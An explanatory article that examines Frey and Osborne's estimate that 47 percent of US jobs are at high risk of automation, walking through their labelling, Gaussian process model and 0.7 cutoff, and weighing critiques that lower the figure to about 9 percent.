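# Automation exposure and the perceived threat to jobs: the Frey and Osborne estimates, Acemoglu's critique and public opposition to AI

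## What do "automation risk" and "exposure" measure?

The best-known estimate of automation risk comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. They scored 702 US occupations from 0 to 1 by how likely it was that machines could do the whole job. They put about 47 percent of US employment in occupations at high risk (a score above 0.7), 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

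Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure is an estimate of the share of employment that machines could take over, judged by technical capability alone, at some unspecified time "perhaps a decade or two" away. People often repeat it as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs will disappear, but Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They also based the estimate on the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 and did not consider which occupations would grow or shrink for other reasons.

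The paper does invite the misreading, though. It is titled "The Future of Employment", and some of its sentences go well beyond the disclaimer. Frey and Osborne write that high-scoring occupations are likely to be replaced by computers "relatively soon", and they even suggest treating the probability scale as a rough timeline. Because their estimate has no date, it is hard to quote without adding one.

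### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Most estimates of automation risk and exposure start by dividing work into tasks. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as a unit of work that produces some output, and a skill as a capability that a worker brings to it. Checking an invoice is a task, a job is a bundle of tasks, and an occupation is a category of jobs in official statistics, such as "accountants and auditors". The distinction matters because machines usually take over tasks without eliminating the occupation. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed this literature, gives the examples of secretaries and software engineers, whose daily work has changed with technology but whose occupations still exist.

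The lists of tasks mostly come from O*NET, a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers over 900 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements. Because the statements differ between occupations, the database also rates occupations on standard scales, so researchers can compare, for example, dentists with roofers. The Department counts nearly 277 of these descriptors and gathers much of the data from people who do the work.

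The database was not designed to measure automation, and its ratings can mislead anyone who uses them that way. The economist Alan Blinder ran into a similar problem when he tried to rank jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), he pointed out that telemarketers score high on a standard rating for communication with people outside the organisation, which sounds like a measure of personal contact but treats emails and face-to-face meetings alike.

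Researchers build two kinds of score from this material. *Automation risk* is the estimated probability that machines could do all the work of an occupation or a particular job. The 47 percent figure is based on such scores. *Exposure* is how much AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, whether it replaces the worker or helps. The newer scores for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are mostly exposure scores. A program that halves the time a lawyer spends on contracts raises the lawyer's exposure but may not change the automation risk. Epoch AI complains that much of the literature blurs the difference between full and partial automation, and that most scores ignore cost and give no timeline.

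### One bookkeeper, four questions

The official occupation "bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" has 28 listed tasks in O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Operating accounting software tops the list with an importance of 94 out of 100. Checking postings for errors gets 92, answering telephones and other general office work 81, and matching order forms with invoices 78. Take one such bookkeeper. There are at least four things to ask about her and the machines:

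1. Could a machine do her tasks?
2. Would a firm pay for it to do them?
3. Would firms then employ fewer bookkeepers?
4. Does she expect to lose her job?

*Technical feasibility* is whether a machine could do the work at all, leaving aside cost, law and demand. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a score of 0.98, which is close to a definite yes, and ranked only 31 of the 702 occupations higher. They counted an occupation as automatable only if machines could do all its tasks, so the score covers handling phone calls and awkward discrepancies as well as data entry.

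A firm deciding whether to automate a bookkeeping clerk's job also weighs the clerk's wage, a median of $50,670 a year in May 2025, against the price of the software, the trouble of reorganising the office around it, and the cost of mistakes. Frey and Osborne explicitly left such considerations out of their estimates, but they mention two cases in which factors other than the technology itself may have affected adoption. Cotton spinners first mechanised in eighteenth-century Britain, where wages were high relative to the price of machinery. In 2011, British ministers scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it.

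Adoption also varies a great deal within an occupation, which a single automation score for the occupation doesn't show. When O*NET asked bookkeeping clerks how automated their job was, 21 percent answered "highly", 27 percent "moderately", 17 percent "slightly" and 35 percent "not at all". The exact shares are only a rough guide because each respondent decides what counts as automated.

Employment is even harder to predict, because it depends on demand for bookkeeping. In the March 2012 edition of its page *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 1,898,300 of these jobs in 2010 and projected 14 percent growth by 2020. It expected software to help clerks do their jobs without reducing the need for them, while new businesses and stricter financial regulation added to the work. In the August 2026 edition, the Bureau reported 1,532,400 jobs in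 2025, about 19 percent fewer than in 2010, and projected a further fall of 6 percent by 2035. It now says that software lets firms do the same amount of work with fewer people.

The Oxford score therefore pointed in the right direction, unlike the official projection. But the job's score for complete automation was 0.98, and a dozen years later a million and a half people still held it. This does not refute the score, which has no date, but it shows that a job can be rated almost certainly technically feasible to automate and still employ many people. A score built from task ratings does not measure what economists call the *equilibrium effect*, the effect on jobs and wages after firms, prices and workers have all adjusted.

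Two bookkeepers with the same score could reasonably have different expectations about keeping their jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to lose 85,600 jobs over ten years, or fewer than 9,000 a year. It also expects about 144,100 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work. The occupation could therefore shrink as projected without any dismissals, and a bookkeeper who believes the projection could reasonably expect to keep her job. Another, whose employer has just bought a system that reads invoices, might reasonably expect to lose hers.

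### Routine tasks

The practice of sorting tasks by what computers can do goes back to the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), they called a task *routine* if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windshield into place on an assembly line and adding up a column of figures are both routine. A task is *nonroutine* if nobody understands its rules well enough to write them down as a program. Their examples include driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, which most adults can do without being able to explain how. They took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote: "We can know more than we can tell."

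Crossing this distinction with the one between manual and mental work gave them four predictions about computers:

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work | Record-keeping, calculation, bank-teller service: computers replace much of the labour | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual work | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly: computers replace much of the labour | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect either way |

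A one-line model explains why the same machine can hurt one worker and help another. Write *R* for routine labour, *N* for nonroutine labour and *C* for computers. Output is then

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ · Nᵝ

where β lies between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together, so a computer is a perfect substitute for a routine worker, and the routine wage falls with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour multiplies that sum. More computing therefore raises what an extra hour of nonroutine work produces, and with it the demand for people who can do such work.

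US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model fairly well. On a scale that sets the 1960 average at 50, Autor and colleagues found that nonroutine work with other people had risen to about 62 by 1998, while routine mental work had fallen to about 44. The shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly. Autor and colleagues estimated that changing tasks could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates after 1970, and that almost half of this effect came from changes within occupations. This complicates scoring occupations, because a job's tasks can change while its title stays the same.

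The older model classed bookkeeping as routine, but in 2003 it classed truck driving and legal writing as non-routine. Frey and Osborne argued that non-routine tasks could be automated too, because a machine with enough data can learn a pattern that no programmer could spell out. Google, for example, had announced in 2010 that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne instead based the limits of automation on what machines still did badly in 2013: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and dealing with people.

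### Blinder's ranking of jobs that could move abroad

The method of scoring whole occupations came from fears about offshoring. In the 2000s Americans worried that cheap telecommunications would send office work to India and China, and Blinder ranked 817 occupations by how easily that could happen. He first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as child care workers and taxi drivers do. This question alone ruled out 533 occupations, which employed 92.6 million of the 130.3 million workers he covered. For the others he asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the team and, if so, whether the whole team could move, as a factory can. He then gave each occupation an index number up to 100, using his own judgement of the task descriptions. Data entry keyers got 100 and bookkeeping clerks 84.

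Blinder would have preferred a mechanical ranking, but the one he considered, by the economist Lori Kletzer, rated lawyers and judges "96% tradable" and data entry keyers 7 percent. He kept to his own judgement and admitted that other people might not reproduce his ranking. Depending on where he drew the line, he classed 22 to 29 percent of US jobs as potentially offshorable. He did not estimate how many would actually move offshore, saying only that it would be a fraction of these.

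In their Oxford paper, Frey and Osborne followed Blinder in using the task descriptions, holding the mix of jobs fixed and declining to predict actual losses. They even used his phrase "perhaps a decade or two". But Blinder said his index only ranked occupations and warned readers not to treat it as a probability, whereas Frey and Osborne combined human judgement with a statistical model and reported probabilities. An index value of 84 means little on its own, but 0.98 sounds like a 98 percent chance of something happening.

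Bookkeepers rank high on both lists, so the fall in their employment since 2010 may be due partly to software and partly to work moving to clerks abroad. Job counts alone cannot separate the two causes.

### Threat and opposition

These scores don't measure what people believe. *Personal threat* is a person's belief that AI endangers their own job, and *societal threat* is the belief that it endangers jobs in general. *Opposition to AI* means wanting AI slowed, restricted or kept out, which people express in polls, votes or protests.

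Frey and Osborne retell an old story that has all three in it, with a knitting machine in place of AI. In 1589 William Lee invented a stocking frame and asked Elizabeth I for a patent. She refused, saying it would ruin her subjects by taking away their employment. The hosiers' guilds opposed him so fiercely that he left the country. Unlike the guild members, the Queen had no livelihood to lose to the machine, though Frey and Osborne suspect that the guilds' fears lay behind hers.

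From such cases they conclude that workers will probably resist technologies that make their skills obsolete and permanently cut their earnings. This is plausible, but it depends on several steps, any of which can fail. The bookkeeper with a score of 0.98 may not feel threatened. If she does, she may prefer retraining to restrictions, or think that restrictions would only send the work elsewhere. A person in a safe job may also oppose AI out of concern for a neighbour, or for reasons unrelated to work. The British doctors who resisted electronic records worked in a sector where most occupations scored as low risk.

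If a survey's only question is whether AI will destroy jobs, it measures societal threat and can't show whether respondents fear for their own jobs. If a researcher combines the answer with others about personal worry and support for regulation into one "anxiety about AI" score, that score can't be used to test whether fear for one's own job leads to opposition. Worry alone does not count as opposition, so a bookkeeper who fears for her job but would vote against restricting AI feels a personal threat without being an opponent.

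## How did Frey and Osborne arrive at 47 percent?

Frey and Osborne had no direct data on how new technology would affect jobs. The ideal experiment, they wrote, would compare two identical closed economies, one with the technology and one without. They couldn't learn much from the past either, because firms had barely begun to use most of this technology. So they and a group of machine-learning researchers judged what it could do in 70 of the 702 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgments to score them all.

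Frey and Osborne started from the strong premise that, by 2013, engineers could already automate almost any task, given enough data, unless it ran into one of three unsolved problems, which they called bottlenecks. They kept the equation of Autor and colleagues but replaced routine labour with "susceptible" labour, which included everything outside the bottlenecks. If the premise overstates what machines can do, the 47 percent is too high.

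### Labels for 70 occupations

The judgements drew on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department. For each of the 70 occupations, the group read the O*NET job description and task list, then asked whether the tasks could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. An occupation got a 1 if the answer was yes for every task and a 0 otherwise.

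A task is "sufficiently specified" if somebody can state its goal clearly enough to measure whether a machine has met it. Under the big data condition, the group had to assume that the necessary examples would be available, even if nobody had collected them. The question concerns the equipment of 2013 and includes no future date.

The group also allowed for work that firms could simplify to suit a machine. Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company, put bar-code stickers on the floor to help its robots navigate. Builders can similarly assemble parts of a house in a factory, where robots don't have to cope with weather and uneven ground. An occupation could therefore receive a 1 even if no robot could do the work as people did it at the time.

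Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. Of the 70, 37 got a 1, according to Coelli and Borland's *Behind the headline number* (2019). Those 37 included cashiers, taxi drivers, dishwashers, paralegals and, more questionably, accountants and auditors. Surgeons, clergy, lawyers, plumbers, hairdressers, waiters and economists got a 0.

### Three bottlenecks and nine ratings

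The other 632 occupations had no labels, so Frey and Osborne needed data that covered all 702. They chose nine of O*NET's standard ratings to represent the three bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O*NET ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped work space and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

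The first bottleneck concerned robots, which could do repetitive factory work but struggled to identify objects in a cluttered room, handle irregular ones, and recover after dropping something. Creativity was hard to automate because nobody could define what makes a new idea valuable precisely enough to put it into code, though programs could easily produce new drawings or tunes and some already did. For social intelligence, Frey and Osborne cited the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which judges hold typed conversations with a person and a program. The programs had so far failed to pass as human.

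Eight of the nine ratings measure the level of ability an occupation requires. O*NET defines the scale with examples. For manual dexterity, screwing a light bulb into a socket requires a low level, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery a high level. The ninth rating, for cramped work spaces, measures how often the worker has to get into awkward positions.

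The researchers read task descriptions, but the model used only these nine numbers for each occupation. Bookkeeping clerks were not among the 70 labelled occupations, so nobody at the workshop decided whether a machine could check postings or answer the office telephone. The bookkeeper's score of 0.98 means that her occupation's ratings are similar to those of occupations the group labelled 1.

### From ratings to a probability

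Logistic regression is a simple way to connect ratings and labels. It gives each rating a weight, adds up the weighted ratings and converts the total into a probability. A higher rating for originality therefore always moves the probability in the same direction, whatever the other eight ratings are. Frey and Osborne wanted to allow for more complicated patterns, such as one rating mattering only when another is high.

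They therefore used a *Gaussian process classifier*. It gives every occupation a hidden score, *f*, which can be any positive or negative number, and assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. The method starts with a very large family of smooth functions for *f* rather than one formula, gives more weight to those that fit the 70 labels, and combines their predictions for the other occupations. An occupation whose ratings closely match those of several occupations labelled 1 gets a high score. If an occupation resembles nothing in the training set, its score stays near zero.

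The logistic formula turns the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. For a score of 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1 divided by 1.43 is 0.70, the cut-off for high risk. A score of −0.85 gives 0.30, the cut-off for low risk. The bookkeeper's 0.98 corresponds to a score of about 3.9. A one-point increase changes the probability less when the score is already high. Going from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while going from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

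These calculations treat *f* as known, but the model gives only a range of plausible values for it. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) sets out the general approach, which is to average the probability over that range. Suppose that *f* is equally likely to be −1.15 or 2.85. Its average is still 0.85, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.24 and 0.95, which average 0.59. The occupation would drop from high to medium risk only because *f* was less certain. A probability near the middle can therefore mean either that an occupation has a mixture of easy and hard features or that the model has little data from which to estimate *f*.

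### Testing the model

To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. They did this 100 times with different halves and averaged the results. Their main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

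The Gaussian process model scored 0.894, and a close variant scored 0.893. The linear model, equivalent to logistic regression, scored 0.827. The three models ranked in the same order on a second measure, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Frey and Osborne used the top-ranked model.

An AUC of nearly 0.9 is good for a model that learns from 35 examples at a time, but it measures only agreement with the workshop's labels. If the group had consistently overrated machines at a certain kind of work, the model would have learned the mistake and scored just as well. Frey and Osborne carefully used one symbol for the hand label and another for whether an occupation is truly computerisable, which they said one can judge only after the occupation has been computerised. They also took the test as evidence that slightly different training occupations would have given similar results. That is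 reasonable for another selection from the same 70 occupations, but the test can't show how a different group of experts would have labelled them.

In the published list, six of the 70 occupations used to train the final model scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from their labels. Frey and Osborne wanted such disagreements, since they regarded the labels as imperfect measurements that the broader pattern could correct. Surveyors and judicial law clerks were labelled 1 but scored 0.38 and 0.41. Four occupations labelled 0 scored above 0.5: managers of transport, storage and distribution (0.59), maids and housekeeping cleaners (0.69), hunters and trappers (0.77) and waiters (0.94).

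Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, defended the result for waiters, writing that the algorithm "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. This is weak evidence. Eatsa shows that some customers will accept a restaurant designed to do without waiters, and firms often do automate work by redesigning it. But it does not show that machines could do everything a waiter does in an ordinary restaurant, which is what a 1 was supposed to mean. The correction mattered for the headline figure because it put every waiter in the United States into the high-risk group.

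### From 702 probabilities to 47 percent

The last step is simple arithmetic. Frey and Osborne took the number of people employed in each occupation in 2010, added up the jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7, and divided by the total:

high-risk share = jobs in occupations above 0.7 / jobs in all 702 occupations

The 702 occupations covered 138.44 million jobs, so 47 percent is about 65 million. Frey and Osborne left out another 4.6 million jobs in catch-all categories for which O*NET had no ratings. Jobs with a probability of automation below 0.3 made up the low-risk 33 percent, and the 19 percent in between were medium risk.

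Every occupation with a probability above 0.7 counts in full, whatever its exact score. Heavy truck drivers, at 0.79, count as much as telemarketers, at 0.99. Janitors, at 0.66, don't count at all, and neither do drivers of light delivery trucks, who got a 1 from the workshop but 0.69 from the model. The result therefore depends on the 0.7 cutoff, for which Frey and Osborne gave no particular reason. The 47 percent is the share of workers whose occupation was more than 70 percent likely to be automatable according to the model, not an average probability or the chance that a typical worker will lose a job.

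### Which jobs scored high

Most workers in transport and logistics fell into the high-risk group, along with most office and administrative support staff and production workers. Frey and Osborne were more surprised that the group also included many service, sales and construction jobs. Although sales workers deal with customers, many of their jobs, such as cashier and rental clerk, need little persuasion or negotiation. Jobs in management, education, health care, engineering, science and the arts were mostly low risk, and repair and maintenance jobs were mostly medium risk.

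The model also gave very different scores to some jobs in the same workplace, such as paralegal (0.94) and lawyer (0.035). Frey and Osborne concluded that automated legal research would help lawyers in the medium term while replacing their assistants.

The average ratings in each risk group give some idea of what drove the scores:

| Average rating | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
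| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Cramped work space | 19 | 37 | 31 |

The low-risk jobs in this model are mostly those that require originality or social skills, which clearly separate them from the rest. Manual dexterity offers little protection on its own. High-risk occupations require more of it than low-risk ones, the opposite of what one would expect of a bottleneck to automation, and Coelli and Borland point out that it was not clearly related to the 70 labels either.

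Frey and Osborne found a strong negative relationship between an occupation's probability of automation and both its median wage and the share of its workers with a bachelor's degree. They saw this as a break with the recent past. Since the 1980s, computers had mainly replaced people in middle-income routine jobs, while employment grew in well-paid professions and low-paid services. They expected the low-paid service jobs to be replaced next, and advised workers in those jobs to acquire creative and social skills.

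### Two waves with a plateau between them

Most employment lay near the two ends of the probability scale. Frey and Osborne suggested reading the scale as a sequence in time. In a first wave, machines would replace most workers in transport, offices and factories. Automation would then slow during a "technological plateau", because automating the remaining manual jobs would require better robot perception and dexterity, which would come gradually. A second wave would reach managers, teachers, scientists and artists only after engineers had overcome the bottlenecks in creative and social intelligence.

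The probabilities don't support this reading. A probability of 0.9 means that, under the model, an occupation is quite likely to belong with the automatable ones. It doesn't indicate when the occupation will be automated, because neither the labels nor the nine ratings include any information about time. The "decade or two" was Frey and Osborne's own expectation. Coelli and Borland also think the gap in the middle is probably a by-product of the method, since a logistic model trained on a roughly even mix of ones and zeros tends to produce predictions close to zero or one.

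The order has not held up well either. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a reappraisal written in 2023 after the arrival of ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as low risk. They now accepted that AI could handle many online social interactions, as well as creative work that recombines existing ideas. They still considered complex manual work relatively safe. So AI had reached part of the second wave, while automating much of the work on the plateau still required better robots.

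They nevertheless expected the three bottlenecks to hold "for the foreseeable future" without major breakthroughs, and doubted that larger models alone would change much. This was too cautious. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) examined each bottleneck and found that all three had narrowed. A Boston Dynamics humanoid robot can recover after dropping an object, one of the specific failures on the 2013 list. Several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56 percent for people. Spotify has announced that most of its developers no longer need to write their own code, although Frey and Osborne had given developers of application software a 0.042 probability of automation. A low score like this reflects what looked difficult in 2013 and is poor evidence that a job is safe today.

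### What they left out, and what they said anyway

Frey and Osborne left wages and the price of machines out of their estimate, but they expected labour to become more expensive relative to capital in the long run, which would make automation more profitable. They also did not predict legislation or public acceptance. California and Nevada, for example, were then changing their laws to allow driverless cars, and other states would have to do the same. They noted that people forecast technology badly, citing the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who claimed in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

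Two further omissions matter more for employment. The probabilities refer to full automation, so they leave out the common case in which a machine takes over some tasks and the worker spends more time on others. The paper also covers only the jobs that technology removes, which Frey and Osborne call the "destruction effect". They say that an opposing "capitalisation effect", in which companies move into highly productive industries and hire people there, has historically been stronger. They did not estimate this effect, so the 47 percent does not account for the jobs it creates.

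Frey and Osborne are much less guarded elsewhere in the paper. They write that computers are likely to replace high-scoring occupations "relatively soon" and that most of the remaining employment in production jobs is "likely to diminish over the next decades". Both statements are forecasts, although Frey and Osborne qualify the second as taking the point of view of technological capabilities. In the conclusion they are slightly more careful and define jobs at risk as those they expect "could be automated relatively soon". The word "could" limits that definition to an estimate of feasibility.

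The forecast's time frame also varied between presentations. In slides for a talk, *Technology at Work*, Frey and Osborne said they had used their data "to predict automatability by 2030", although the paper refers to an unspecified number of years. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* received the paper in September 2015 and published it online a year later, as Frey and Osborne (2016), and in print in 2017. The journal version's abstract no longer mentions 47 percent, but the text still includes the suggestion to treat the probability axis as a rough timeline.

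By 2018, Osborne and Frey were insisting that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. This description fits their method, but not everything they had written.

They also compared their estimate with the decline of farm work to explain how they want people to read it. In 1900, more than 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture, and now less than 2 percent are. They argued that somebody estimating in 1900 how many jobs new technology could replace would probably have arrived at a similar figure. They also note in their slides that unemployment was 5 percent in 1900 and 4.2 percent in 1999. On this reading, machines could take over nearly half of today's jobs over several generations without leaving more people out of work.

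## How well does the 47 percent figure stand up?

Frey and Osborne ranked 702 occupations by their risk of automation and counted the jobs near the top. Either the ranking or the count can be wrong without the other. If participants in the Oxford workshop overestimated machines equally at every kind of work, the ranking could still be right even though 47 percent was far too high. If they overestimated machines only at office work, bookkeepers would rank too high compared with plumbers, and changing the cut-off would not fix that. Most critics attack the count, but some of their objections also apply to the ranking.

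### Were the 70 labels right?

The workshop gave accountants and auditors a 1, meaning automatable, although O*NET listed 17 tasks for them. These included interviewing workers to check compliance with the law, discussing regulatory matters with company officials, supervising audits and developing new record-keeping systems. Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how the group agreed on a 1. The label does look wrong under the group's own rule, which required that the equipment of 2013 could do all of an occupation's tasks. The mistake matters beyond accountants because the model also used this label to score occupations with similar ratings.

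The assumption that "big data" would be available can distort the ranking of occupations as well as the count, because it makes automation look easier in some occupations more than in others. Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1 were professional or technical, such as cost estimators and claims investigators. Coelli and Borland found that O*NET rates 12 of the 13 as average or above on "getting information". People in these jobs spend part of their time collecting the data that the experts had to assume would be available. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, makes a similar point about taxi drivers, whose label depends on vast data sets about roads, weather and driving behaviour. He thinks that gathering those data is as important a question as whether robots can handle irregular objects.

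Frey and Osborne argued that labelling only the occupations they felt sure of reduced the risk of bias. But confident people can all be wrong in the same direction. The American Action Forum's policy brief *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that choosing the jobs on which everyone agrees selects only for agreement. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, shows how such an error would spread. If the experts tended to regard jobs they knew at first hand as safe, the model would learn to treat whatever ratings those jobs share as protective, and would underrate the risk in every other occupation with similar ratings.

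Coelli and Borland suspect that the group overestimated what could be automated, because specialists tend to overrate the effects of their own field, as surgeons have done with their operations, but this is only an analogy. Labels from a second panel, or at least a record of how much the first panel disagreed, would be better evidence, but Frey and Osborne published neither. Blinder did more to check his offshoring index. According to Lippolis, Blinder compared it with a mechanical ranking, one by a human resources professional and one by a team at Harvard Business School. The rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, were 0.16, 0.38 and 0.6, so even careful people can disagree a good deal when they rank the same jobs.

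### What the statistical model could not fix

The model's AUC of 0.894 measures only agreement with the labels, and it comes entirely from easy cases. All 70 labelled occupations were ones whose label had seemed obvious, such as dentists and data entry keyers, whereas the other 632 include every occupation the group was less sure about. Lippolis objects that machine learning works reliably only if the training examples resemble the cases the model is then applied to. The model therefore probably ranks the other 632 less accurately than 0.894 suggests, though nobody can say how much less without labels for some of them.

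The all-or-nothing labels make this worse. A job with one task that machines can't do gets the same 0 as a job made up entirely of such tasks, so the labels don't show how hard each job is to automate, even though readers use the scores mainly to compare jobs in this way.

Lippolis also criticises the half-and-half test of the model. The usual methods make better use of scarce data, for example by training on 69 occupations and predicting the one left out, for each of the 70 in turn. This criticism is less serious, because the half-and-half split is more likely to have understated the accuracy than inflated it: a model usually learns less from 35 examples than from 70. Still, Frey and Osborne reported only the average over their 100 splits, 0.894, so some splits may have given poor results.

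### Skilled hands and high scores

Frey and Osborne treated manual dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, but occupations that require more of it tend to get higher automation scores. Coelli and Borland compared the final scores with each of the nine ratings in turn. An occupation with a predicted probability of 1 has a manual dexterity rating about 1.1 points higher, on average, than an occupation with a probability of 0. This is a large difference, since the 70 labelled occupations average only 1.8 on that rating. The ratings for finger dexterity and cramped work spaces also rise with the scores. Only the creative and social ratings fall as the scores rise, as expected for bottlenecks.

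The result is less contradictory than it seems, because jobs that require manual skill tend to require less originality and persuasion. A sewing machine operator can therefore score high in spite of her dexterity. Coelli and Borland suggest this explanation in a footnote. When they put all nine ratings into one logistic regression on the 70 labels, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces lowered the chance of a label of 1, other things equal. But finger dexterity and negotiation raised it, although a bottleneck to automation should lower it. With nine overlapping ratings and only 70 occupations, none of these estimates is very firm.

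Calling manual work a "bottleneck" implies that a job can't be fully automated if machines can't do its manual part, however little creativity the job needs. To learn this, the model would have needed many examples of jobs that are safe only because of their manual work, and it had very few. Coelli and Borland class 11 of the 70 labelled occupations as routine manual, and the workshop labelled all of them 1 (automatable) except plumbers.

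The ranking of manual jobs is therefore its weakest part. Wolters compares airline pilots, whom the model scored at 0.18, with operators of industrial trucks and tractors, at 0.93. He thinks flying is much easier to automate than driving these vehicles because an aircraft operates in a more structured environment, and he cites an estimate that the average Airbus pilot flies by hand for only three and a half minutes per flight. The pilots' score may still be defensible, because full automation would have to handle emergencies. It's harder to justify rating a forklift driver in a crowded yard as almost certainly replaceable.

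### The cut-off

Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share with cut-offs other than 0.7 and with two simpler models they fitted to the same labels and ratings. Their figures leave out the self-employed, so the original method gives 48 percent on their data instead of 47.

| Cut-off for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's model | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with squares and interactions |
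|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 58% | 57% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 43% | 49% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 38% | 51% |
| 0.95 | 17% | 31% | 47% |

The share of employees at high risk on Frey and Osborne's scores ranges from a sixth to almost two thirds, depending on the cut-off. No evidence favours 0.7 over the alternatives, so "47 percent" is far more precise than the method allows. Moving the cut-off doesn't change how occupations rank. Bookkeeping clerks, at 0.98, count as high risk at every cut-off in the table.

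The other two columns show that Frey and Osborne's unusual choice of model did not produce the large number, since both simpler models put even more employees above 0.7. The last column hardly changes with the cut-off, but this is not evidence of reliability. That model has about twenty terms and only 70 labels to fit, and a model that flexible tends to push its predictions towards 0 and 1.

### Scoring jobs instead of occupations

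Frey and Osborne gave all workers in an occupation the same score, and acknowledged that this ignored differences between them. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, tried to score each worker's job individually. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adults that includes questions about how often people sell things, exchange information, influence others or work with their hands.

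The survey recorded the occupations of American workers only in broad groups, so Arntz and colleagues couldn't tell which of the 702 scores belonged to whom. They solved this by repeated guessing:

1. They made one copy of each worker for every Frey and Osborne score that might apply, and gave the copies equal weight.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts the score from the worker's tasks and other characteristics.
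3. They shifted weight towards the copies whose scores were closest to the prediction.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until the weights settled.

In symbols, the weight of copy *j* of worker *i* is

wᵢⱼ = f(ŷᵢ − yᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ f(ŷᵢ − yᵢⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is the score attached to the copy, ŷᵢ is the prediction for the worker, and *f* is the normal bell curve, which is highest when the two agree. The final prediction ŷᵢ is the worker's own automation risk.

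"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" (2016) estimates that only 9 percent of American workers have jobs with at least a 70 percent probability of being automatable. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. Most of the paper's probabilities fall in the middle of the scale, whereas Frey and Osborne's cluster near 0 and 100 percent.

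Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop to tasks that are hard to automate, which people do even in high-risk occupations. Using another American survey with detailed job titles, they found that only 24 percent of bookkeeping clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The share was 4 percent among retail salespeople, whose probability of automation Frey and Osborne had estimated at 0.92.

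Differences between workers in the same occupation can lower the count of high-risk jobs. Suppose 100 bookkeepers have an average automation risk of 0.80. If each is assigned that average, all 100 are above the 0.7 threshold. But suppose 50 of them only process invoices and have a risk of 0.95, while the other 50 also meet clients and sort out disputes and have a risk of 0.65. The average is still 0.80, but only 50 are above the threshold.

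Variation can also raise the count. If the average were 0.60, scoring the occupation as a whole would put nobody above the line. But 20 of the bookkeepers might have a risk of 0.90 and the other 80 a risk of 0.525, which gives the same average and puts 20 above the line. Whether variation lowers the total depends on where the averages lie.

### Can variation explain a fall from 47 to 9?

It can't do so alone if the occupations keep their averages. Where an occupation's average risk is *m*, the share of its workers above 0.7 must be at least

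(m − 0.7) / 0.3

because nobody's risk can exceed 1. For real bookkeepers, with a score of 0.98, this comes to 93 percent. However much their jobs differ, at least 94 out of 100 must stay above the line. Applying the formula to Coelli and Borland's cut-offs, which go up in steps of 0.05, gives a minimum of about 29 percent of all US employees. To get down to 9 percent, a re-estimate has to lower the averages of the high-scoring occupations, and not just spread workers out around them.

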